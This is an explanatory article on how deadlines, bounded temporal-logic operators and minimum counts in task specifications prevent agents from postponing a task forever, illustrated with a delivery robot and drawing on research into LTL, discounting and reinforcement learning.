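# Deadlines and minimum counts in task specifications, and how they prevent indefinite postponement

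## What a task specification asks when it says "eventually"

A task specification states precisely what an agent, such as a robot, a piece of software or a program that learns by trial and error, has to bring about. A designer can include a deadline, which sets a time by which something must happen ("deliver within ten steps"), or a minimum count, which sets how many times it must happen ("deliver at least five parcels"). Both close a gap that is left when a specification only requires the agent to do something eventually. An agent that waits another day has not broken that requirement, and the same will be true tomorrow. Indefinite postponement occurs when the agent keeps waiting forever, so that the requirement can still be met at every moment but never is.

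### States, traces and satisfaction

A delivery robot in an office building must bring parcels from the mail room to staff who request them. At each step the robot is in some state, which covers everything relevant at that moment: where the robot is, what it carries and which requests are open. It then takes an action, such as moving along a corridor, handing over a parcel or staying put. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each situation, possibly at random. A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces, with the steps numbered from 0. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that lists the states and actions and gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. For example, a trolley might block the corridor one time in ten.

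The usual way to tell a learning agent what to do in an MDP is a reward, a number that the designer attaches to states or steps. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total, normally with discounting, which multiplies later rewards by a factor below one for each step of delay. A specification works differently: a trace either meets it or does not. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow logical instructions, defines the satisfaction probability of a specification φ under a policy π as

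Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)],

where τ is a trace that the policy produces, ⊨ means "meets", and the indicator 1(·) is 1 for a trace that meets φ and 0 for one that does not. In words, it is the chance that a run of the policy meets the specification.

A task specification can identify the right behavior in cases where a reward does not. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that carries over to the robot. On one route the robot is certain to scrape a wall for one step before it arrives. On another it usually arrives cleanly, but with probability p it gets stuck against a wall forever. The designer wants the best chance of arriving without touching a wall, so the second route is right for any p below one. Suppose the designer instead uses rewards, with +1 for arriving, a penalty r for each step against a wall, and a discount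 factor of 0.8. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the robot prefer the second route. If p is 0.3, no penalty does. A stuck robot incurs r at every step, which adds up to 5r after discounting, so the expected penalty is 1.5r on the second route and only r on the first, and raising r makes the second route look even worse. The probability of satisfying the specification ranks the two routes correctly in both cases and needs no tuning.

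### Four formulas read aloud

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about traces. Most of this literature uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. As *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) makes explicit, LTL formulas refer to an MDP only through labels on its states. The robot's specification uses two labels: "request" holds at a step when someone asks for a parcel, and "delivered" holds at a step when the robot hands one over. The operator F means "eventually", now or at some later step, and G means "always", from now on.

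| Formula | Read aloud | A trace that meets it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| F delivered | At some step, the robot delivers. | The first delivery comes at step 10 million. | The robot never delivers. |
| G(request → F delivered) | Whenever a request comes in, a delivery follows, at once or later. | Requests at steps 3 and 20, deliveries at steps 9 and 31. | Requests at steps 3 and 20, a delivery at step 9, none afterwards. |
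| G F delivered | At every step, a delivery is happening or still to come. | A delivery at every hundredth step, forever. | A thousand deliveries, then none. |
| F≤10 delivered | The robot delivers within ten steps. | The first delivery comes at step 10. | The first delivery comes at step 11. |

Littman and colleagues call the first three patterns goal guarantee, response and progress, but *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) calls the third "recurrence". If nobody ever calls the robot, it meets G(request → F delivered) by doing nothing, but G F delivered still requires it to keep making deliveries forever. The first pattern is an eventual obligation, a requirement with no deadline. The last is a deadline-bounded obligation, shorthand for "delivered now, or at the next step, or at the one after, and so on up to the tenth".

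LTL formulas describe infinite traces. If a run stops, the convention is to repeat its final state forever. In the version of the logic for finite traces, the end of the trace acts as an implicit deadline. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, illustrate this with a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually eats" is enough. On an infinite trace, the specification's author has to include the melting in the formula.

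### Ten steps or ten million

At one step per second, step 10 million comes almost four months after the start. A trace with a delivery at that step satisfies F delivered and scores 1, the same as a trace with a delivery at step 10. A policy that always delivers at step 10 million therefore has the same satisfaction probability as one that always delivers at step 10, and an agent that maximises this probability has no reason to prefer either.

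No finite log can show that the robot has violated F delivered. Even if a complete log of the first million steps contains no delivery, a delivery at the next step would satisfy the formula. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses this feature to define a whole class of requirements. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some infinite continuation that satisfies it. In contrast, a finite log can show a violation of the bounded formula F≤10 delivered, because once steps 0 to 10 have passed without a delivery, nothing the robot does later can make the formula true.

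In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (1998) argued that it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because observing the answer would take infinitely long. In his view, people want a program to finish within, say, a hundred years, and "eventually" is an approximation to that. He still thought the approximation useful, because a proof that a program eventually terminates shows that it has no infinite loops and spares the prover distracting detail about timing. Such a proof is less useful to someone who has only the log than to someone who has the program and can prove things about it.

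### Waits that grow

When requests repeat, a trace can satisfy G(request → F delivered) even if the waiting times grow without bound, as Jacobs, Tentrup and Zimmermann (2016) point out in *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis*. Suppose the robot answers the first request after 1 step, the second after 2, the third after 4, and keeps doubling. Every request gets its delivery, but at one step per second the twenty-first wait lasts twelve days and the thirty-first lasts thirty-four years.

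*Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) considers a lift controller whose response time grows without limit from one call to the next. The controller meets its specification but would be unacceptable in practice. The paper therefore requires that some bound b exist, the same for every call, without fixing its value. *Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger) does the same for schedulers, replacing "not postponed forever" with "not postponed more than k times in a row" for some unknown k. This requirement adds nothing for a single delivery on a single trace, because any completed delivery took a finite number of steps, but with repeated requests it rules out the doubling robot.

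### Three failures that look alike

A parcel is still in the mail room at step 500, and the designer cannot tell from the log which of three different things has gone wrong.

The robot may be unable to do the task because, for example, the lift is permanently out of order and the addressee works on the fourth floor. Then the satisfaction probability of F delivered is zero under every policy, and the fault lies with the building or with whoever set the task. The robot may also have made the task impossible itself, by dropping the parcel down the lift shaft at step 40. Lamport calls a specification "machine closed" if a system that has followed its step-by-step rules can always still meet the eventual part. In a building with an open lift shaft, this isn't guaranteed unless the rules forbid the robot from going near the shaft.

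Or the robot may be slow and deliver at step 900. It still fully satisfies `F delivered`, even if the designer complains that this is too late, because the specification sets no deadline.

The robot may also sit at its charging dock forever, even though the way is clear and the trip is short. This is indefinite postponement. Some available policy would satisfy the specification with probability one, but the robot's own policy satisfies it with probability zero. If the delivery comes, the designer can tell from a longer log that the robot was only slow, but no log is long enough to establish that a robot will never move. For that, the designer has to examine the policy and a model of the building.

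People who verify ordinary programs often rule out this last failure by assuming weak fairness, which means that if an action stays possible forever, the system eventually takes it. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) expresses this as an LTL formula under which a permanently available task must occur. The assumption is reasonable when an operating system's scheduler chooses what runs next. It is much less reasonable when the agent's own policy chooses, because assuming that the robot is fair towards the action "deliver" assumes the behaviour that the specification was supposed to secure.

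### What designers mean by it

Few people who write "eventually" would accept a thirty-four-year wait. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*, observe that designers tend to read F ("eventually") as an abstraction of F≤k ("within k steps") for some unknown k, and that they often find it unacceptable for a system to satisfy the formula without a bound on the wait.

Leaving out k can be reasonable because the right value may depend on a system that does not exist yet, or change when the system changes. A very large k also makes the machinery for checking the formula very large. Chatterjee and colleagues add that "eventually" keeps its meaning when what counts as a step changes. If an engineer replaces the robot's controller with one that ticks ten times as fast, they have to rewrite every deadline given in steps but can keep F delivered as it is.

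The remark about designers is the judgement of three experienced researchers, not a survey finding. Surveys of LTL users bear on it only indirectly. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked people to turn English sentences into formulas, and 28% of the answers from researchers and 47% of those from students were wrong. Some of the researchers' errors came from an "eager" reading of F, apparently one on which F picks out the first moment that something holds. That mistake concerns which occurrence counts, not how long one may wait. In the later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, about a third of the formulas written by respondents from an expert symposium were wrong. So people, even specialists, often write formulas that don't say what they mean, but neither figure measures how many of them have a time limit in mind.

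Writing "eventually" without a deadline is sometimes harmless. Suppose the robot and building together have a finite number of states, and every possible run contains a delivery. Then the wait can never exceed the number of states. If it did, some state would have occurred twice before the delivery, and a run that repeated the steps between those two occurrences forever would never deliver. Kupferman and colleagues give this reasoning for simple requirements. The bound depends on every possible run containing a delivery. If a trolley blocks the corridor at random one time in ten, the robot gets through with probability one, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every run, because any number of blockages in a row is possible.

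For more complicated formulas, the inference to a common bound fails even without chance. Kupferman and colleagues show this with a three-state system that behaves like a robot that stays at its dock for any length of time, may make one last trip, and then stays docked for good. On every run the robot is eventually docked forever, but it can delay the last trip for any number of steps, so no single bound k works for all runs. They propose a "prompt" version of "eventually" that requires a common bound without specifying its value.

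A designer who knows roughly how long a wait is acceptable can repair the specification by adding a deadline. For repeated service, this gives the bounded response requirement G(request → F≤10 delivered), under which every request must be followed by a delivery within 10 steps. The doubling robot violates this requirement at its fifth request, when the wait reaches 16 steps.

A deadline doesn't specify how much work the robot must do. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* that two requests followed by one response satisfy the standard request-response formula. That is fine for a diner who waves twice at the same waiter, but not for someone who has put two coins into a vending machine. Similarly, if five colleagues each ask for a parcel, a single delivery satisfies the formula for all five requests, with or without a deadline. The other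 repair is therefore a counting obligation, which requires at least n deliveries. Either repair gives the specification a definite number that the agent can optimise against. If five parcels by step 100 earn full marks, the robot may deliver exactly five, the last of them at step 100.

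## How an optimising agent comes to postpone without end

A robot can stay at its dock forever while choosing one of the best available actions at every step if its specification permits delay, although such a specification does not by itself make an agent delay.

### A tie between waiting and going

Suppose the robot is at its dock with one parcel to deliver and has two actions. "Wait" leaves it at the dock, and "Go" always delivers the parcel one step later. The specification is F delivered, and the robot maximises the probability of satisfying it.

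Agents of this kind usually choose by comparing values. The value of a state is the highest success probability that any policy can achieve from there, and the value of an action is the average value of the states it leads to. Let V be the value of the dock. Going is worth 1, because success is then certain. Waiting leads back to the dock, so it is worth V. The robot can take the better of the two, so

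V = max(V, 1).

This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. V is a probability, so it must be 1. Waiting is therefore also worth 1, and the two actions tie. If the robot breaks the tie by waiting, it faces the same tie at the next step, breaks it the same way, and never delivers, so its actual probability of success is 0.

The value of 1 is correct, because the robot can still deliver with certainty after one wait. But it is calculated on the assumption that the robot will act well later, which this robot never does.

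Breaking ties at random usually helps. A robot that goes with probability 1/1000 at each step will deliver with probability one, after a thousand steps on average. But delivery is no longer certain if the probability shrinks too quickly. If the robot goes with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it has an even chance of never going.

In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study an agent that tries to reach a target before it enters a failure region. They call a policy "thrifty" if each of its actions preserves the best achievable probability of success. A policy is "equalizing" if the average value still outstanding, on runs that have neither succeeded nor failed, shrinks to zero over time. They prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it is both. Waiting forever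 is thrifty but not equalizing, because the outstanding value stays at 1. They also prove that choosing a highest-valued action in each state is enough if every policy is sure to reach the target or the failure region in finite time, a condition that fails when the agent has a "wait" action.

If the designer penalises effort, the tie turns into a preference for waiting. Suppose the trip uses one unit of battery charge, waiting uses none, and the robot minimises its total cost. Its best policy is then to wait forever. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, contrasts such policies with "proper" ones, which reach the goal at finite cost and in a finite expected number of steps. The Bellman equation for the cost C of being at the dock is C = min(C, 1), and every number from 0 to 1 solves it. The smallest of these, 0, is the cost of waiting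 forever, and the largest, 1, is the cost of the best proper policy. A standard algorithm can converge to either, depending on its starting guess. Bertsekas excludes the improper policies by adding a small cost δ to every step before the goal. Waiting forever then has infinite cost, however small δ is, while going immediately has a cost of 1 + δ.

A penalty for each step can lead an agent to prefer failure if failing also ends the run, as one of the reward schemes in Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros shows. Suppose a delivery adds 5 points, each step before the run ends subtracts 1, the addressee is eight steps away and an open lift shaft is one step away. Driving into the shaft then scores −1, which is higher than the −3 for delivering the parcel.

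### One step before the deadline

With the specification F≤10 delivered, the value of being at the dock depends on how much time is left. At step 9, going is worth 1 because it produces a delivery at step 10, while waiting is worth 0 because it misses the deadline, so the two actions are no longer tied. At step 8 and every earlier step, both actions are worth 1 because the robot can wait a step and still deliver in time.

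A robot that favours waiting therefore stays at its dock until step 9 and then goes. The deadline prevents indefinite postponement but gives the robot no reason to leave earlier.

### Trusting the next agent

Waiting is worth 1 only if the robot can rely on its own later behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a puzzle out of this kind of reliance, the procrastination paradox, in a short technical note. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, also describe it in plain words. Each agent in an endless line has one chance to press a button. Every agent wants someone to press it at some time and does not care when. The successor may simply be the same program one step later. The agent whose turn it is reasons as follows:

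1. If it does not press, its successor will be in exactly the same position.
2. The successor will either press or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway.
3. Whatever the successor proves is true.
4. The button will therefore get pressed in either case, so there is no need to press it now.

Every agent in the line reaches the same conclusion, so no agent presses the button. An agent would lose nothing by pressing it, so the agents are not holding back in the hope that others will do the work.

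The third step causes the problem. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that depart from a default action, here pressing the button, only if they can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To take the third step, an agent needs an axiom stating that everything provable from its own axioms is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a system with such an axiom is inconsistent, so it can prove anything, including that it is fine not to press. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of mathematics cannot take the third step, so it presses the button by default. But it also cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, even when the change is obviously safe.

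This matters to researchers who want an agent's good properties to survive when it modifies itself. Demski says in *Understanding Trust* that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time.

One reply to the paradox is that the reasoning has no base case. Each agent shows that the button gets pressed if a later agent presses it, but none shows that any agent will. The problem disappears if the order of successors is well-founded, meaning that every chain of successors ends. In a line of ten agents, the tenth has no successor and must press the button itself, so the other nine can rely on it. The second part of the reply is that nobody needs to worry about the endless case, since real agents have finite lives.

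The diagnosis is right, but there are two objections to the conclusion. First, people can see at once that an endless line of deferring agents never presses the button, so a theory of reasoning that misses this leaves out something people do easily. Second, a finite chain limits how many times an agent can rewrite itself. In one version that Fallenstein and Soares discuss, the agent starts with a theory called T7, which includes the axiom that whatever T6 proves is true. T6 has the same axiom about T5, and so on down to T0. The agent can hand over to a successor that uses T6, but after seven rewrites it can no longer trust a new successor. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, and they report that almost the same paradox affects a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

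They consider another repair more promising. An agent that discounts later rewards can use an endless sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next, and can justify any number of rewrites. Each theory trusts the next only on claims that would fail at some definite time if they were false. "Someone will eventually press the button" is not such a claim, but a claim about the discounted payoff can be. If pressing at step t earns 0.9^t, for example, "the payoff will be at least 0.5" fails once step 6 has passed without a press, because pressing at step 7 earns only 0.48.

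### When a later delivery pays more

Many policies share the top score in the dock example, but no policy has the top score if the reward grows with delay. Suppose the robot earns t points for a delivery at step t. Whichever step it picks, delivering one step later would earn more, yet never delivering earns nothing. The same happens with a bounded reward such as 1 − (1/2)^t.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) traces traps of this kind to agents that expect more reward from a course of action than they can ever collect in finite time. In one example, the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every head. The expected prize is infinite even though every actual prize is finite, so an agent that maximises expected winnings will give up its latest prize and pay a fee to play again, and will keep doing so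 forever, losing money each time.

A designer can accidentally create an incentive to stall. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros consider a reward of 1 at the target, −1 in the failure region and 0 elsewhere, and then add 1 to all three. In a task of fixed length, adding a constant would not change which policy is best. But if the task ends when the agent reaches the target, the agent earns 1 for every step it stays away and 2 for arriving, so it does best by staying away as long as it can.

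An agent that settles for "good enough" instead of "best" can still postpone forever, according to an entry on infinite time in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If producing n units of value now is good enough, then so is postponing, because more will be available later. The entry suggests that the agent should instead judge whole strategies, such as "produce at time 1", "produce at time 2" and "never produce". Never producing is then not good enough. This also works for the robot at its dock, where "never go" scores 0 and "go at step t" scores 1 for every t, but only if the robot sticks to the strategy it chose. If it chooses again at every step, it can pick "go at the next step" each time and never leave, even though each of those plans scores 1.

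If the robot earns t points for delivering at step t, a deadline at step 100 gives it a best policy, which is to deliver at step 100. Discounting also gives it one if the payoff grows slowly enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a payoff of t is worth most at steps 9 and 10. But if the payoff grows by 20% per step, its discounted value still rises by 8% per step (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), so the robot again does better by waiting one more step.

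### Discounting makes the agent hurry

When the payoff is fixed, discounting breaks the tie at the dock between going now and going later. If going at once is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting one step before going is worth 0.9, waiting ten steps is worth 0.35, and waiting forever is worth 0. The robot therefore goes at once, and the specification needs no deadline.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros show that discounting amounts to setting a deadline at a random time. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a one in ten chance at each step that time runs out, with only deliveries made before then counting. The robot can't predict when that will happen, so waiting another step always risks missing the deadline.

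Discounting also gives the robot a reason to take risks. Suppose it can reach the addressee by the stairs in two steps, but falls and breaks three times in ten. A ramp takes eight steps and always works. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the stairs are worth 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 and the ramp is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The robot therefore takes the stairs and satisfies the specification with probability 0.7, although the ramp would have raised that to 1. It would prefer the stairs whenever they work more than 53% of the time.

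In this case, the designer can fix the problem by raising the factor. At 0.99, the stairs are worth 0.69 and the ramp 0.92. For tasks that repeat forever, raising the factor can make things worse. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example that translates into a choice between two delivery rounds, with G F delivered as the specification. On round A, the robot is certain to make a delivery at every second step forever. On round B, it makes a delivery at every step forever with probability α, and otherwise gets stuck before the first one. Each delivery earns 1, with a discount factor γ. Counting from the first delivery, the rounds are worth

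A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.6, A is worth 5.3 and B is worth 6. The robot therefore picks B and satisfies the specification with probability 0.6, although A would satisfy it with certainty. In general, the robot picks B when α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2 for any discount factor, but their formula gives 1/2 only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Their conclusion still holds, because for every γ between 0 and 1 the robot makes the wrong choice at some values of α below 1. A higher γ lowers the threshold, so the robot picks B at lower values of α.

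### Discounting only the deliveries

Voloshin and colleagues propose a fix called eventual discounting. It uses an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels on each state and tracks progress on the formula. Some of the automaton's states are "accepting", and a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton visits them infinitely often. For G F delivered, each delivery causes one such visit. The agent earns 1 per visit, and the discount applies only after a visit, so steps between visits don't reduce the reward. With γ = 0.9, round A is now worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Round B is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot chooses A.

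The paper proves that the policy with the highest eventually discounted value has a satisfaction probability at most 2 log(1/γ) × N below the best possible, where N is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing runs. If N is 5, the shortfall is at most 0.10 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.999. The bound is useless if N is infinite. N can be infinite if the agent may choose from all randomised policies, because a robot with a tiny chance of breaking after each delivery makes a great many deliveries before it fails.

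Eventual discounting also removes the incentive to be quick. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that, for a formula like F delivered, eventual discounting assigns the same return to every policy that eventually delivers, however long it takes. With γ = 0.9, delivering at step 10 and delivering at step 10 million both give a return of 10. At the dock, waiting and going again have the same value. The guarantee still excludes a policy that waits forever, since its return is 0, but an agent that picks any highest-valued action at each step can end up waiting forever.

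A learning agent has a further problem because it starts with guesses about the values of states. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can move either to an accepting state, worth 1, or to a dead end, worth 0. Without discounting outside accepting states, the equation for the dead end is V = V, which any value satisfies. If the agent initially guesses 2 for the dead end, no experience there will correct the guess, and the agent will prefer the dead end. A guess of 2 for the dock would keep the robot there in the same way. The correct values are the only solution if the agent discounts every step, or if the value is forced to zero in every inescapable set of states that contains no accepting state. The second remedy requires the designer or the learning algorithm to recognise the dead ends.

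Jackermeier and Abate discount every step in their own work. They consider speed important in practice, so they accept that the resulting policy may satisfy the formula slightly less often.

### Putting the clock inside the formula

A designer can also build discounting into the specification language. In geometric LTL (GLTL), the language that Littman and colleagues propose, each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at each step. "Eventually delivered" then means that a delivery must come before the operator expires. This gives the robot the same reasons to leave the dock and take the stairs as ordinary discounting does. But GLTL handles Littman and colleagues' wall example correctly, because the formula records whether the robot has touched a wall, so the robot fails once however long it stays stuck.

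GLTL also weakens "always". A robot with a 1% chance of hitting a wall at each step will certainly violate the rule "never hit a wall" over an endless run. If the operator has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, the same robot satisfies the rule about nine times in ten.

Other logics give a trace a score between 0 and 1. Littman and colleagues describe work by de Alfaro and colleagues that adds discounting to computation tree logic, which describes branching possible futures. Almagor and colleagues (2014) added discounting to LTL, with an "eventually" whose score falls the longer the task takes. Their logic also keeps the ordinary operators, so a designer can discount the wait for each delivery without discounting the requirement that every request get one. The score of an undiscounted "always" is the lowest score at any step. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a robot that answers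 every request within ten steps scores at least about 0.35. The robot whose waits keep doubling scores 0, because its waits grow without limit.

The table compares these objectives for the robot at its dock and for the choice between the stairs and the ramp.

| What the robot maximises | Waiting at the dock | Stairs or ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of F delivered | Always ties with going | Ramp |
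| Probability of F≤10 delivered | Ties until step 9, then worth 0 | Ramp |
| Reward discounted by 0.9 at every step | Always worse than going | Stairs |
| Eventually discounted reward | Always ties with going | Ramp |
| Probability of GLTL "eventually", with a 10% chance of expiring per step | Always worse than going | Stairs |
| Expected score of discounted LTL "eventually", with a factor of 0.9 | Always worse than going | Stairs |

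A deadline can also force the robot onto the stairs if the designer sets it at five time steps and the ramp takes eight. If the deadline is eight time steps or more, a robot that maximises its chance of meeting it takes the ramp and sets off in time.

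## Deadlines in temporal logic and how they become a reward

A learning agent works towards a reward, so a designer who has written the formula F≤10 delivered must still turn it into a reward. Designers usually build a small automaton that counts down the steps and attach rewards to its states.

### The bounded operators

The bounded operators all derive from one of them, the bounded until. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, define it for time in whole steps. Let I be a range of allowed waits, such as [5,10]. The formula φ U_I ψ holds at step i if there is a step j, no earlier than i, for which:

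- the wait j − i lies in I,
- ψ holds at step j, and
- φ holds at every step from i to j − 1.

For example, "charged U[0,10] delivered" requires the robot to deliver within ten steps and to keep its battery charged until it does. Replacing φ with "true" gives the bounded "eventually" operator, so F[5,10] delivered means a delivery comes between 5 and 10 steps from now. F≤k is short for F[0,k]. The bounded "always" operator, G[a,b] ψ, means ψ holds at every step in the range. In the bounded response formula, G(request → F≤k delivered), the outer "always" gives every request its own deadline of k steps.

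F[5,10] delivered requires a delivery between steps 5 and 10. A delivery at step 3 is allowed, but it doesn't count toward this requirement because it comes before the lower limit.

### Steps or seconds

Koymans introduced metric temporal logic (MTL), which extends LTL by attaching intervals of real numbers to the operators (Ouaknine and Worrell, *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*). The intervals can be measured in seconds, so a ten-second deadline stays the same when an engineer installs a faster controller.

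With continuous time, an MTL formula can require a delivery exactly ten seconds after every request. Alur and Henzinger proved that no algorithm can decide, for every MTL formula, whether any trace satisfies it. *Partially Punctual Metric Temporal Logic is Decidable* (2014) recounts that they also proved the question is decidable for metric interval temporal logic (MITL), the part of MTL in which no interval is a single point. An MITL formula can require a delivery between nine and eleven seconds after a request, but not at exactly ten.

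This restriction is unnecessary when time comes in whole steps. MTL can then express only what LTL can, though more briefly, and the question is decidable for the whole logic, according to *Bounded Variability of Metric Temporal Logic* (2013). Wang and colleagues call their step-based logic MITL, but their definition allows single-point intervals.

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces yes-or-no labels with inequalities on measured quantities, such as "the robot is less than half a metre from the desk". Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, describe its robustness score, which measures how far the quantities are from breaking the formula. (Time robustness is a separate score for shifts in time.)

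*Time Window Temporal Logic* (Vasile, Aksaray and Belta, 2016) presents a language for robots that do one job after another. It has an operator for holding a condition, one for finishing within a window, and one for starting a task as soon as the previous one ends. "Stay at the desk for 4 steps within the first 10" becomes [H⁴ desk]^[0,10]. In STL it is F[0,6] G[0,4] desk, and whoever writes the formula has to work out that the stay must begin by step 6. In a sequence, the second window opens when the first task ends. Each formula has a time bound, which is the longest it can take to satisfy. Two tasks in sequence with windows ending at 5 and 9 have a bound of 15, because moving from one to the next adds a step.

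### Counting down with an automaton

At any step, F≤3 delivered means "delivered now, or F≤2 delivered holds at the next step". F≤0 delivered means "delivered now". Applying these rules repeatedly produces an automaton that reads the labels one step at a time.

The automaton starts in a state called "3 left". If the robot delivers at step 0, the automaton moves to Done, and otherwise to "2 left". Steps 1 and 2 work the same way, with the automaton moving to "1 left" and then "0 left" if there is still no delivery. At step 3, a delivery leads to Done and anything else to Missed. The automaton never leaves Done or Missed. It has six states, and an automaton built this way for a deadline of k steps has k + 3.

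For G(request → F≤3 delivered), the automaton has to return to its starting state after each delivery.

| State | Delivery at this step | No delivery at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Idle (start) | Idle | "2 left" if there is a request, otherwise Idle |
| 2 left | Idle | 1 left |
| 1 left | Idle | 0 left |
| 0 left | Idle | Missed |
| Missed | Missed | Missed |

The automaton ignores any request that arrives while another is open. This is safe because the oldest request always has the earliest deadline, and one delivery answers every open request. Suppose requests arrive at steps 5 and 7 and the robot delivers at step 8. The countdown for the first request has just reached "0 left", so the delivery meets both deadlines. If the robot misses the first deadline, it has broken the formula even if it meets the second. The automaton therefore needs only one countdown and has k + 2 states.

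One countdown is no longer enough if each request needs its own delivery. Suppose the oldest open request is due now and a second is due either one or two steps from now. If the robot delivers now and again in two steps, it meets the second deadline only if that request is due in two steps. A countdown for the oldest request is the same in both cases, so the automaton needs a queue that records when every open request is due. With at most one request per step, each of the last k steps may or may not have left a request open, so the automaton needs 2^k states for the possible queues, plus Missed. For k = 10, that makes 1,025 states instead of 12. The bounded response formula cannot express this requirement with a single "delivered" label, so the designer needs separate labels for the requests or an operator that counts.

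Even one deadline can make the automaton large. Changing a deadline from 100 steps to 1,000 adds only one digit to the formula but 900 states to the automaton. Designers can track the countdown with a clock variable instead of a separate state for each value, but a learning agent may still have to learn what to do at each value.

### Why the agent needs to see the time left

The designer runs the automaton alongside the MDP and gives the agent a combined state, made up of the MDP's state and the automaton's. For F≤3 delivered, the agent receives a reward of 1 on entering Done and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Its expected total reward then equals its probability of satisfying the formula.

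Suppose the robot is two moves from the addressee and a trolley blocks each move one time in ten. With three steps left, the robot delivers in time if at least two of the three moves succeed, which has a probability of 0.97. With two steps left the probability is 0.81, and with one step left it is zero. The robot's location is the same in all three cases, so its expected reward also depends on the time left.

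The best action can also depend on the time left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a car has to reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and overtaking leaves it where it was in the remaining 10% of cases. With one step left, it should overtake, because that gives a 0.8 chance of reaching the exit instead of 0.5. With two steps left, staying in the queue first and overtaking only if necessary gives a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. An agent that cannot see the time left has to behave the same way in both situations. In the experiment, an agent with the remaining time in its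 input learned to adapt, while agents without it settled on various worse strategies.

In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns 1 for jumping and then loses 1 at every remaining step, so it should jump at the last step. In a ten-step run, an agent that cannot tell the steps apart does best by never jumping, and so earns none of the available reward.

Hiding the time from the agent also distorts what it learns. In a third task, on a small grid with runs of three steps, each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching a goal gives 20 or 50. The agent without a clock averaged its experience of states with enough time left to reach a goal and states with too little, so it learned to set off for goals it could not reach in time. The agent with a clock stayed where it was in those cases.

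An agent does not always need to be given the time. If every run has the same length, an agent with a memory can count the steps itself. An agent that only has to finish as soon as possible may not need the time at all. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) uses this to save memory. Before each run, its agent chooses between a policy that tries to complete the timed task as soon as possible and one that only collects other rewards, and neither policy needs to track the time.

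Otherwise, the designer has to accept the extra states. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) gives figures for a drone that picks up a load, delivers it and returns to base, with a time window for each stage. The grid and the automaton together have 154 states. Adding time multiplies this by the length of the run, so windows of 20, 30 and 40 steps give 9,548, 14,168 and 18,788 states.

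The drone also earns rewards for monitoring the area, and it uses the time left to decide when it can spare the steps to do so. Suppose it is four moves from finishing, each move goes as planned at least nine times in ten, and a bad move sets it back by at most one move. With eight steps left, it can still finish after two bad moves, so its chance of finishing is at least 0.96. With four steps left, every move has to go as planned, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.66. The algorithm rules out monitoring actions that could push this minimum below a chosen level. With that level set at 0.7, the drone completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 training runs. An ordinary learner rewarded only for completing the task did so in 35.8%, because it first had to discover how to complete it.

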